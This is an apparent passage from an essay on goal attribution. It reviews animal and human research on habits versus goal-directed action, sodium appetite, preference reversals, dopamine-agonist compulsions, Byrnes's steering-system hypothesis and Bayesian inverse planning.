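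In the lever task, pressing the lever drops a pellet into a tray, and the rat must go to the tray to eat it. If the pellet's reward $R$ is 1 and the lever always works, going to the tray has a value of 1, and so does pressing. After the rat has been ill, $R$ falls to 0. The next time the rat evaluates this chain of actions, both have a value of 0, even though it has never pressed the lever for a repulsive pellet.

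The other way is to store a value for each action and adjust it after each experience. Drummond and Niv describe the adjustment in words, and the standard formula for it is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward that arrives immediately and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error: what the rat got, plus what it can now expect, minus what it had expected.

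Let $\alpha$ be 0.1 and both stored values be 1 when the pellets become repulsive. The rat presses, and a pellet drops. Going to the tray still has a stored value of 1, so the prediction error is zero and the value of pressing stays at 1. The rat then eats, gets a reward of 0 where it expected 1, and the value of going to the tray drops to 0.9. The second time, pressing leads to a situation worth 0.9, so the value of pressing drops from 1 to 0.99. The rat would have to work for many repulsive pellets before it stopped pressing. In a devaluation test, no pellets come. Their absence also lowers the stored value, but it does so equally in the control rats, and the test measures the difference between the groups.

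The rat also cannot correct a stored value by reasoning about it. The value sums up past rewards without recording which food they consisted of, so the rat cannot link it to the illness. But acting on a stored value requires almost no computation, while tracing every possible sequence of actions soon becomes impractical, as it does when thinking ten moves ahead in chess.

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses both methods and acts on whichever estimate is more certain. Each method yields an average estimate $\bar{Q}$ and a variance, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. The value that guides behaviour is then

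$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \bar{Q}_{\text{model}}(s,a) & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_{\text{model}} < \mathrm{Var}_{\text{stored}}, \\ \bar{Q}_{\text{stored}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The probability that an animal takes an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value and a larger $\beta$ makes the animal choose the highest-valued action more consistently. Variance here measures the animal's uncertainty about an action's value, not the randomness of its outcomes. If a rat knows that a lever delivers a reward half the time, it is certain of the lever's value.

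In simulations, calculated values were more certain than stored values early in training, because one new experience immediately affects the calculation for every action that leads to it. Stored values pass the same information back only one step at a time. With more training this disadvantage disappeared, and each extra step of calculation added some error. After long training the stored value therefore controlled the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while the calculated value still controlled going to the tray, which is one step away. When the task had two actions and two foods, there was less experience of each, and calculated values remained more certain even for the lever.

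Rats show the same pattern. Extensive training makes lever pressing insensitive to devaluation when there is one lever and one food, but not when rats choose between two actions that bring different foods. The agreement is only qualitative, and the evidence is weaker for tray visits than for lever pressing. In the main experiment, the effect on tray visits was statistically significant only when the analysis pooled intact rats with two groups that had brain damage.

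Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested full, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. If one goal had governed the whole sequence, they should have kept doing both actions or stopped both. The theory explains this difference by each action's distance from the food, as it does for the lever and the tray.

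Having eaten the food while full can make rats cut back on the more distant action too. The usual explanation is that rats must taste the food while full to learn that it is then worth less to them. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting confirms what the rat's model already contains, making the calculated value certain enough to control the action. If they are right, rats should cut back without this tasting if an experimenter has disabled their stored-value system. On the usual explanation, they would still need to taste the food.

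### Does stored value explain habit?

In people, only half of this theory has held up well. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play an online game in which they chose between two abstract images. Each image led to its own box 70% of the time and to the other image's box 30%. A box sometimes contained a 25-cent coin.

Suppose someone picks the left image, is taken to the box that the right image usually leads to, and finds a coin there. A person who uses a model of the game will tend to switch to the right image, because it is more likely to lead to that box again. A person who relies on stored values will tend to pick the left image again, because a coin followed it. Across 200 trials, Gillan and colleagues could estimate how much each player used each strategy.

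The experimenters then told the players that the container for one type of coin was full, so further coins of that type would earn nothing. Each choice cost a cent, so it made sense to stop playing for those coins. People who had relied more on a model were more likely to stop. But people who had relied more on past reward were no more likely to keep playing for them, although the theory implies that they should have formed habits. A second experiment with 95 people showed the same pattern.

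Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose a different division. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, explain that on this view calculated and stored values both belong to goal-directed control, and habits contain no values at all. A habit comes from repetition alone. The simplest rule of this kind would give each action a strength $H$ and update it by

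$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[c - H(s,a)],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent has just taken action $a$ in situation $s$ and 0 if it took another action there. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting strength of 0, ten repetitions in a row raise $H$ to about 0.65, whether they earn a fortune or nothing. Reward still matters indirectly, since people seldom repeat what does not pay.

Unlike the stored-value theory, this proposal predicts that a person who repeats an action without ever being rewarded for it will form a habit. There was no direct experimental evidence for the proposal when Watson and colleagues wrote, but Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) have since supplied some in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They built one task that varied how often people chose an option independently of how much reward it gave, and another that offered no external reward. People formed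 stronger habits for the choices they had made more often. These habits were largely unrelated to measures of habit from older tasks, and those measures were also largely unrelated to one another.

The disagreement affects how much of a goal one can read into a habit. A stored value reflects how good an action's results used to be, so an agent that acts on it picks the action that has had the best results, whereas a strength built by repetition reflects only what the agent did. On both theories, the outcome's current value makes no difference to the action, and the causal claim about that outcome is false. A goal may still be part of the habit's history. The man who rides the Thursday bus out of habit presumably started because he wanted to hear music.

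### Damage that turns actions into habits

Brain damage can change whether a rat's action is habitual or goal-directed. Drummond and Niv report that rats with damage to the outer part of the upper striatum stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, press for worthless food after only moderate training, so their pressing no longer depends on what the food is worth.

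Daw and colleagues list several areas besides the prelimbic cortex where damage has the same effect, including the inner part of the upper striatum, part of the amygdala, the taste area of the insula and, in a monkey study, the orbitofrontal cortex. A goal-directed action requires remembering what the lever produces, knowing what the food is currently worth and combining the two, and an animal that lost any of these abilities would fail the test. The lesions therefore suggest that goal-directed action depends on a circuit rather than on a goal held in the prelimbic cortex, and none of them made a rat pursue something else.

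The mathematical model contains something like a goal store, which may suggest that the brain does too. The model keeps utilities separate from transitions, so changing the utility of pellets could redirect the simulated rat without altering its map of the task. The behaviour of real rats is evidence that the value of a pellet can change while knowledge of the lever stays the same. It doesn't show that the brain keeps the two in separate parts, because a single network that mixes them could produce the same behaviour. In a devaluation test, the experimenter changes the food's value by making the rat ill or letting it eat its fill, without directly altering any particular part of the brain.

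Outcome devaluation can therefore establish the causal claim without settling the location claim. Its logic doesn't depend on the subject having a brain, so researchers can run the same kind of test on an AI agent.

### The search for habits in people

People sometimes act out of habit, as when someone who has moved house drives home to the old address, but researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce habits in a laboratory.

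Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty published the first apparent success in 2009. Thirty-one people pressed keys in a brain scanner for two snacks, one sweet and one salty, with a different abstract image signalling each. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. They all then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and were tested on the keys again without receiving any snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

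De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to produce such an effect between 2011 and 2016. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so, which made one of the pedals pointless. Students who had trained longer were no more likely to press that pedal. A version with loud noise instead of shocks also failed, as did a task with symbolic rewards and two repetitions of the snack experiment. A total of 16 people would have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one found in 2009, and De Wit and colleagues tested at least 24 in each group.

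Four laboratories then repeated the snack experiment in a preregistered study of more than 300 people. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, found no significant effect of training at any site. When they combined their results with those from 2009 and from de Wit and colleagues' two repetitions, people cut back on the snack they were full of by an average of 0.54 standard units after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily have produced it.

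About a third of the people clearly cut back, while about two thirds responded almost equally for both snacks, a difference hidden by the averages. In an analysis that Pool and colleagues had not planned in advance, people who reported little of the emotional side of stress, such as worry and discontent, seemed goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. People who reported a lot of it already seemed habitual after moderate training. That would explain why training made no overall difference. It might also explain why the original study did find an effect, since anxious people may avoid studies in scanners. But Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment inside a scanner and again found no effect of training.

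Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest instead that many of the apparently habitual people still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test. Some may have wanted it for later, others may have thought a high score would please the experimenter, and others may simply have been bored. All of them would have been pressing for a reason, but the test would have classified them as habitual.

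To check, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one reward by turning it into a loss. Of the 107 people they analysed, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The length of training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped responding for the devalued reward. Those who continued tended to be people for whom the devaluation had not worked, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. The team found the same relationship when they reanalysed the data from Pool and colleagues and from Gera and colleagues. They did not find the link with stress in the new experiment. The study had a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of training, but it could have missed a small one.

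Contingency degradation avoids the problem of leftover appetite, but it has also failed to reveal habits. Molinero and colleagues trained people to press a key when they saw a shape. In each second, pressing had a 60% chance of earning coins and not pressing had no chance, so $\Delta P$ was 0.6. In the test, pressing still had a 60% chance but not pressing had a 90% chance, so $\Delta P$ was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second could expect 72 rewards, and someone who never pressed could expect 108. In the first experiment, with 50 people, one shape had 24 blocks of training and another had 6. The table shows the share of seconds in which people pressed in each of the three experiments.

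| Experiment | Less trained shape: training, then test | More trained shape: training, then test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88%, then 36% | 90%, then 38% |
| 2 | 88%, then 63% | 92%, then 62% |
| 3 | 91%, then 38% | 91%, then 40% |

People pressed much less when pressing became counterproductive, and four times as much practice made no noticeable difference to this. But they varied a lot in whether they noticed that the rule had changed, and someone who kept pressing because they had not noticed was acting on an outdated belief.

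One explanation for all these failures is that people do form habits but can override them when they have time to think. In experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite, people made the old, practised response when they had to respond very fast, but the correct one when they had longer. Nebe and colleagues put the time limit at up to about 600 milliseconds. However, *Assessing the Validity Evidence for Habit Measures Based on Time Pressure* (2025) found that two such measures each gave reliable scores, but people who scored high on one did not tend to score high on the other. In *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications*, long training on people's own phones made the practised actions more automatic but did not make them robustly less sensitive to devaluation.

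The animal research suggests another explanation. The snack experiments gave people two actions for two rewards, and rats trained that way also tend not to form habits. If the human tasks are similar enough, one would expect them not to produce habits either. But Watson and colleagues note that animal studies often use too few animals, which is a particular problem here because researchers infer a habit when they find no difference. An animal may also fail to cut back because it is confused, has not learned the task or is trying things out.

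A devaluation test gives stronger evidence when the agent stops acting than when it carries on. If the agent stops after the outcome loses its value, and a proper control group does not, the difference is hard to explain without internal states about the outcome. If the agent carries on, it may have a habit, a mistaken belief or a different goal from the one the experimenter had in mind.

### The same movement under different control

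A movement alone does not show whether it is goal-directed or habitual, and the same animal can make the same movement either way. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice pressed the same lever for the same pellets in two settings. In one setting the food depended on how many times they pressed, and in the other on how much time had passed since the last pellet, so that pressing faster earned hardly any more. The mice's pressing was goal-directed in the first setting and habitual in the second, so whether such a mouse presses "for the food" depends on which setting it is in.

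Watson and colleagues raise the possibility that an animal also alternates rapidly between goal-directed and habitual presses during one test, which would make an intermediate total a mixture of the two. They also describe how a goal can set off a routine that then runs by itself. For example, someone who means to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work may follow the familiar route straight past it. Missing the turn serves no goal, even though the drive as a whole does.

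Attributing a goal to the concert-goer should thus involve specifying an action and the circumstances in which she performs it. On her first visit, she may choose each bus because it leads to the hall. After fifty visits, she may board the first bus simply because she sees it, while still choosing her seat in the hall by where she can hear best. If roadworks close the usual route the following week, she may have to plan the journey again and choose a different bus because of where it goes. "She is travelling to hear the concert" could therefore be true of her first journey, false of part of the fifty-first and true again a week later, without any change in how much she likes music.

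## How bodily state and setting change what people want

In the devaluation tests, rats learned that a food had turned bad by eating it and falling ill. A change in the body can alter what an animal wants without this kind of learning, as *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed with salt.

Twelve rats each had a tube that squirted liquid into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, with a sound, the tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by no liquid. The rats could neither cause nor prevent the squirts. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever.

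After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that create the brain signals of severe sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the levers came out again without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, when their facial reactions showed that they liked it. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

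### Why one stored value is not enough

The rats must have remembered which taste followed which lever, and their brains must have combined that memory with their present need. If a rat had stored only a value of −1 for the salt lever, the value would still have been −1 at the test, since the rat had no new experience of the lever or the salt before then, and it should have backed away. Multiplying the value by the strength of the rat's need would have made it more negative, since doubling −1 gives −2. Adding a bonus to every cue would have made the other two levers more attractive as well, which did not happen.

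Robinson and Berridge describe the combination with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\tilde V(s_t)$ is how attractive the cue is now, $r_t$ is its learned value, $\kappa$ reflects bodily state, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes later. If $r_t = -1$ and nothing comes later, a rat in its normal state ($\kappa = 1$) gives the lever a value of −1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If sodium shortage raises $\kappa$ to 10, the value becomes about +1.3. To fit the experiment, $\kappa$ must rise only for the salt cue, so the calculation still depends on what the cue predicts.

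The rats' approach to the lever was not a goal-directed action in the strict sense, since gnawing the lever had never produced salt. When an animal must act to get an outcome, a new bodily need often fails to guide it. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes rats that learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty did favour the lever. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that, in earlier experiments, rats short of sodium similarly did not use learned actions to get salt until they had tasted it in that state. What attracts an animal can therefore change instantly without its plans changing too.

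### A fixed need and a changing appetite

The rats' attitude to salt reversed, but something about them stayed the same. One candidate is a set point, the level at which the body tends to keep a quantity such as sodium. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe models in which the reward from food or drink is the amount by which it brings the body closer to a set point. In the simplest version, an outcome that moves the body from level $H$ to level $H'$, when the set point is $H^*$, has the reward

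$$r = |H - H^*| - |H' - H^*|.$$

If the set point for sodium is 10 and a squirt of salt water adds 3, a rat already at 10 moves 3 away from the set point, so its reward is −3. A rat at 4 moves 3 closer, so its reward is +3. The formula is the same for both rats, and the rewards differ only because the rats started at different sodium levels. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies a model of this kind to the craving for sodium.

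People's appetites shift in the same way, often for one food at a time. In the snack experiments, some people cut back only on the snack they had just eaten, which a general loss of hunger would not explain. Similarly, a diner may refuse more pasta and then order cake. "She wants pasta" would have been true at seven o'clock but false by nine. More stable descriptions of what someone wants tend to predict less about what they will do next. "She wants to eat well" would have been true all evening, but her friends could not have used it to predict what she was about to order.

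### Preferences that depend on the question

A preference can also reverse while the body stays much the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

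Both bets are worth a little under $4 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for it. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they asked a higher price for the long shot 83% of the time. Carelessness would not explain this pattern, because the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and asking more for the safe bet, occurred in only 6% of the cases where it could have.

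These students were only imagining the bets. In a later experiment, 14 others played for money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving a final one. The two rates were 56% and 11%. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reports that the pattern also appeared among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and that economists who tried to discredit it reproduced it instead.

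Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to differences in how people price bets and choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and lower it to account for the chance of losing, usually by too little, so a $16 prize raises the price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people give more weight to the chances of winning. Later research supports this account, finding that the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, which are harder to convert into a price.

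The effect also appears outside gambling. In one study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved each life more cheaply. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of looking them up on an inner list. If so, the question of which programme someone preferred all along may have no answer.

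How far this undermines goal attribution depends on the options. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets of nearly equal average value, all of which they thought the students would like to play. The question changed which bet the students preferred, but not their wish to win money. But Slovic also applies the idea to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He notes that reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people made the same choices repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. The concert-goer may have no settled preference between this concert and an equally good play, yet clearly prefer either to an evening in a bus shelter.

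### Value for the purpose at hand

An instruction can change the brain's value signals within a single session. In most studies of these signals, people choose the option they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the most useful for the task. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated reward from usefulness for the task by having people pick either the best or the worst of four consumer goods they had rated earlier.

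Suppose someone has rated four goods 8, 7, 6 and 1. Asked for the worst, they pick the one rated 1, which is 6 points below the average of the others. Activity in the brain's value regions should then be low if it follows reward, but high if it follows the task, because the item is a very clear answer to the question. Among the 30 people scanned, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum followed the task. Choice speed also followed the task. When all four goods were attractive, people found the best one faster and the worst one more slowly.

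However, the same regions also tracked how rewarding the four goods were overall, whichever question people were answering. People's ratings of how much they liked each set tracked this overall reward too, so picking the worst item did not make people want it. Frömer and colleagues suggest that the brain may appraise the goods and choose among them in parallel.

Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, varied people's purpose more than the question they were asked. Participants imagined that they had crash-landed on a desert island with a cargo of 120 everyday items. To escape, they would need either to light a signal fire or to anchor a boat until morning. A wooden chair would be useful for the fire, while a safe would be useful as an anchor. Participants rated every item for both purposes. On another day,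 they lay in a scanner and chose between pairs of items while the purpose switched back and forth.

Participants' choices followed their ratings for the current purpose. Neither their ratings for the other purpose nor the items' prices predicted what they chose. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex during the choices showed the same pattern. Castegnetti and colleagues then trained a classifier, much like a probe, to tell useful items from useless ones by the activity in this region under one purpose, and tested it under the other. It was right 52.0% of the time, a small but statistically significant improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was about the same, 51.8%, when the purpose stayed the same.

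If the region does use a common code for usefulness, the code shows that a person has found a good item but not what it is good for. The brain would then have to represent the purpose in some other way, there or elsewhere. In both experiments, the experimenter told people the purpose, and they adopted it at once, without any new reward to teach them.

Molinaro and Collins argue from findings like these that goals help to determine what counts as a reward. A marathon time of three hours 55 minutes will please a runner who hoped to break four hours and disappoint one who hoped for three hours 45. The usual models of reinforcement learning start instead with a given reward, and the agent learns to pursue whatever leads to it. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that their theory is somewhat circular, because people also choose goals partly by how rewarding they expect them to be, and suggest that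 this circularity might help to explain habits and addiction.

Value signals may also vary with a person's way of choosing. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek, 2024) found that activity in the striatum reflected whichever of two methods better explained a person's choices: comparing whole options or comparing them one attribute at a time. A drug that blocks dopamine made people rely less on their usual method. The striatum result fits the doubts about a single common currency of value.

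### When a drug changes what someone pursues

People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, which makes it hard for them to move. Many take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate the brain's dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found such disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without the disease. This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the drugs from that of the illness. Among the patients, however, the risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonist. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, compared treated and untreated patients directly. Every compulsive behaviour it covered was more common among patients taking dopamine agonists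 than among patients who had never taken them, and most were also more common than among patients who had stopped. Across all the patients in the survey, the rates were:

| Behaviour | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Binge eating | 23.2% |
| Compulsive shopping | 15.1% |
| Excessive pursuit of hobbies | 14.7% |
| Hypersexuality | 11.7% |
| Compulsive use of Parkinson's medication | 9.4% |
| Pathological gambling | 4.2% |

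About 45% of patients had at least one of these behaviours, far more than in the Spanish study, partly because the survey counted more kinds. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 2.6% to 34.8%. None of these studies assigned patients to treatment at random, so patients who took the drugs may have differed from those who did not. The Spanish patients with compulsions were also more likely to have had an impulsive personality or similar problems before the disease. But the link with dose and the lower rates among patients who had stopped taking the drugs suggest that the drugs are a cause.

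A dopamine agonist acts on receptors across much of the brain and doesn't specify an activity such as gambling or shopping. Which activity a patient takes up presumably depends on their history, their surroundings and how their brain responds. A diffuse chemical change can therefore alter what a person pursues without rewriting any single record of their goals. Such a record could still exist, because the drug might act on its inputs. A compulsion also doesn't necessarily replace a person's other goals, since someone can lose money at roulette every night and still be trying to save for retirement.

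The gambler and the salt-starved rat may be driven by different mechanisms. Robinson and Berridge draw a parallel with addiction, and in their rats, the combination of salt lever and sodium shortage strongly activated regions that receive dopamine. However, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on animals' appetite for salt.

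### Byrnes's steering system

Steven Byrnes, who studies human motivation to learn how future AI might be controlled, thinks the brain does have a compact source of motivation. Like the proposal in Asterisk, his account separates a large part of the brain that learns from a small, mostly hardwired part. He calls the small part the "Steering Subsystem" and places it in the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of its innate circuits makes eating salt good when the body is short of it. The steering system has no direct access to what the animal understands. It receives a limited set of learned predictions, such as that a salty taste is imminent, and returns a signal that makes the current thought or plan more or less attractive.

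On this account, the injections did not change the rats' learned prediction that salt was coming, but they changed how the steering system responded to it. Byrnes explains the thirsty rats by adding that predictions of bodily effects fade quickly with delay and distraction. The salt followed its lever immediately, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk over and drink it. When that rat pressed, its steering system would have received no prediction of a drink, so thirst could not make pressing more attractive.

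Longer plans have to depend on a separate, learned estimate of how well things are going, which fades much less. Byrnes gives the example of someone whose crush will date them only once they have a proper job. Two months later, they are checking the spelling in a cover letter. Their heart doesn't race the way it would if the crush walked in, but enough of the attraction has spread back to the earlier steps of the plan to keep them working on it.

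There is firm evidence that sodium shortage triggers hormones that act on specific brain structures, and that it can make a salt cue attractive to a rat that has never found salt pleasant. Some innate link between the need and the taste must exist, because the rats had no opportunity to learn it. The rest of this picture is conjecture, namely that such links lie only in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that the brain divides cleanly into two systems, and that human ambitions ultimately depend on the smaller one. The division may be less clean than Byrnes suggests, because Robinson and Berridge note that one of the sodium hormones acts on the extended amygdala as well as on the brainstem, and Byrnes counts part of the extended amygdala among the learned predictors. He presents his framework as a hypothesis worth understanding and does not try to prove it. He has also revised it since an earlier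 post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he now labels out of date.

If he is right, the steering system would be a source of drives. It would resemble a goal store in one respect, because the injections changed what the rats approached and apparently left their knowledge of the levers unchanged. But an experimenter can adjust such a system only along dimensions that evolution provided, such as salt, water, warmth or perhaps company, and not for a particular goal such as going to tonight's concert. A drive makes certain kinds of result attractive, while a goal specifies a particular result to bring about. One drive can support many goals, and one goal can draw on several drives.

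People also don't usually aim at satisfying a drive. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* argues that pleasure mainly serves as a learning signal that marks a result as worth pursuing again, and that only a true hedonist acts for the pleasure itself.

Byrnes's proposal is therefore compatible with the first premise of the argument from brains to networks, since people could have a steering system but no goal store. It does make people a weaker precedent for goals in networks. If human goals grow out of innate drives, people are not evidence that goals can arise without such drives, and a trained network may have nothing equivalent.

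### How a goal outlasts a mood

A student working towards a degree will be hungry, tired, bored or in love at many points before she finishes, and on many evenings she would rather do almost anything than study. We can still correctly say that she has the goal of getting the degree, because she keeps coming back to it. After a holiday or an illness she picks up her books, and when a course she needs is full she finds another that counts towards the same degree. If having the goal meant feeling drawn to the degree at every moment, she would lose it and regain it daily.

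Several things bring her back. She remembers what she decided and why. Her plan divides the degree into courses and deadlines, and passing a course can become rewarding in its own right. Having committed to the degree may also keep her working toward it. Molinaro and Collins describe a game in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they had set off, a disruption sometimes moved them nearer to the other target. Switching would then have been quicker, but they typically stuck to their original target, so the value of the targets cannot explain what they did. Something about having chosen must have persisted, though it is a guess that the same holds for a degree.

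Other people also help keep the student working toward her degree. Molinaro and Collins report that people often pick up goals by watching others pursue them, and she may have enrolled because her friends did. Her parents now ask how it is going, her tutor expects an essay on Friday, and she has paid the fees. Some of what sustains the goal is in her calendar and the university's records, not in her brain. None of these supports looks like a goal store by itself. If she forgot her original reasons, the deadlines and the tutor might still keep her working until she graduated, and if she lost her calendar, she could reconstruct most of it from memory.

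The same supports can also keep her going after she has stopped caring about the degree. She may hand in the essay only to avoid an awkward conversation with her tutor. She would carry on even if she learned that the degree no longer led to the career she had wanted, but she would stop if her tutor and parents lost interest. Treating her as pursuing a degree would still predict her behaviour, but states about the degree would no longer be causing that behaviour.

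Sometimes a goal fades without any decision to drop it. A student might miss one term because of money, then another because of a job she turns out to enjoy. She sincerely says she intends to finish her degree, but when asked how much of her salary she would give up to go back, she names a very small sum. She is still enrolled but hasn't opened a textbook in two years. Her friends could reasonably disagree about whether she is still trying to finish.

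## How goals are inferred from behaviour

The student's friends have to infer whether she still wants the degree from what she does, because they cannot look inside her head. People do the same with nearly everyone they meet. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe this as planning in reverse. Planning means working out which actions would achieve a goal, and an observer reverses this by working out which goal would have led someone to take the actions they took.

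The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal}).$$

$P(\text{goal})$ is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the actions. $P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})$ is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

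Suppose a neighbour sees the concert-goer set out and thinks she is equally likely to be heading for the concert hall or for a restaurant. At each of three junctions, she takes a turn that someone going to the hall would take with probability 0.8 and someone going to the restaurant with probability 0.3. All three turns together have a probability of $0.8^3 = 0.512$ under the first goal and $0.3^3 = 0.027$ under the second. The equal priors cancel out, so the probability that she is going to the hall is

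$$\frac{0.512}{0.512 + 0.027} \approx 0.95.$$

After the first turn, the probability was only 0.73. The prior matters too. If the neighbour had known that she hardly ever went to concerts and had started by giving the hall a 5% chance, the same three turns would have raised it only to about 50%. With equal priors, the neighbour can also predict what she will do at a fourth junction of the same kind by averaging over the two goals, which gives $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.3$, or about 0.77.

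The figures of 0.8 and 0.3 come from an assumption that people act fairly efficiently. In Baker and colleagues' model, every step carries a penalty, and an agent is more likely to take an action if it leads to the goal with a smaller total penalty. As in Daw and colleagues' formula for an animal's choices, a parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent favours such actions. A single detour is strong evidence against a goal when $\beta$ is large, but when $\beta$ is small, no route is strong evidence for or against any goal.

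The result compares only the explanations the observer has thought of. If the concert-goer is following a friend, the neighbour's 95% means little. The man who rides the Thursday bus out of habit would take the same turns as someone who wanted to hear the music, so an observer who considers only destinations will misread him. Observers can allow for this by adding habits to the explanations they consider. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, models of this kind infer habits, among other things, much as people do.

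### Guessing where a dot is going

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze. The dot represented an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

While the dot followed a path that was about the shortest route to both A and B, people rated the two about equally likely to be its goal. They became confident once it stepped towards one of them. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. If the dot went round this wall, people began to think B less likely well before the dot turned towards any goal, presumably because a dot going to B would have used the gap.

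Baker and colleagues compared several models with these ratings. In the first, the goal was whatever the dot had last moved towards. In the second, the dot had a single fixed goal. The third allowed for stops along the way, and the fourth allowed the goal to change. The fourth matched people's ratings best in this experiment. The choice between such models also matters in ordinary life. A woman who suddenly turns round in the street and runs back may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand.

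Observers' prior beliefs affect which explanation they choose. *What people learn from punishment* describes an inverse planning model that predicted how such beliefs would shape people's conclusions about an authority's motives after they saw how it responded to an act.

These models describe how people attribute goals, but they don't show that the attributions are true. Participants gave sensible ratings of the dot even though it was a drawing and had no goals.

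### How far such inferences can be trusted

People see goals in the movements of simple shapes. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box with a flap for a door. Nearly all the students described the shapes as characters who chased, fought and hid from one another. Baker and colleagues note that such displays can have this effect even on adults told not to interpret them that way. An observer who considers only goals will always find one that fits best, so the observer also has to consider that there may be no goal at all.

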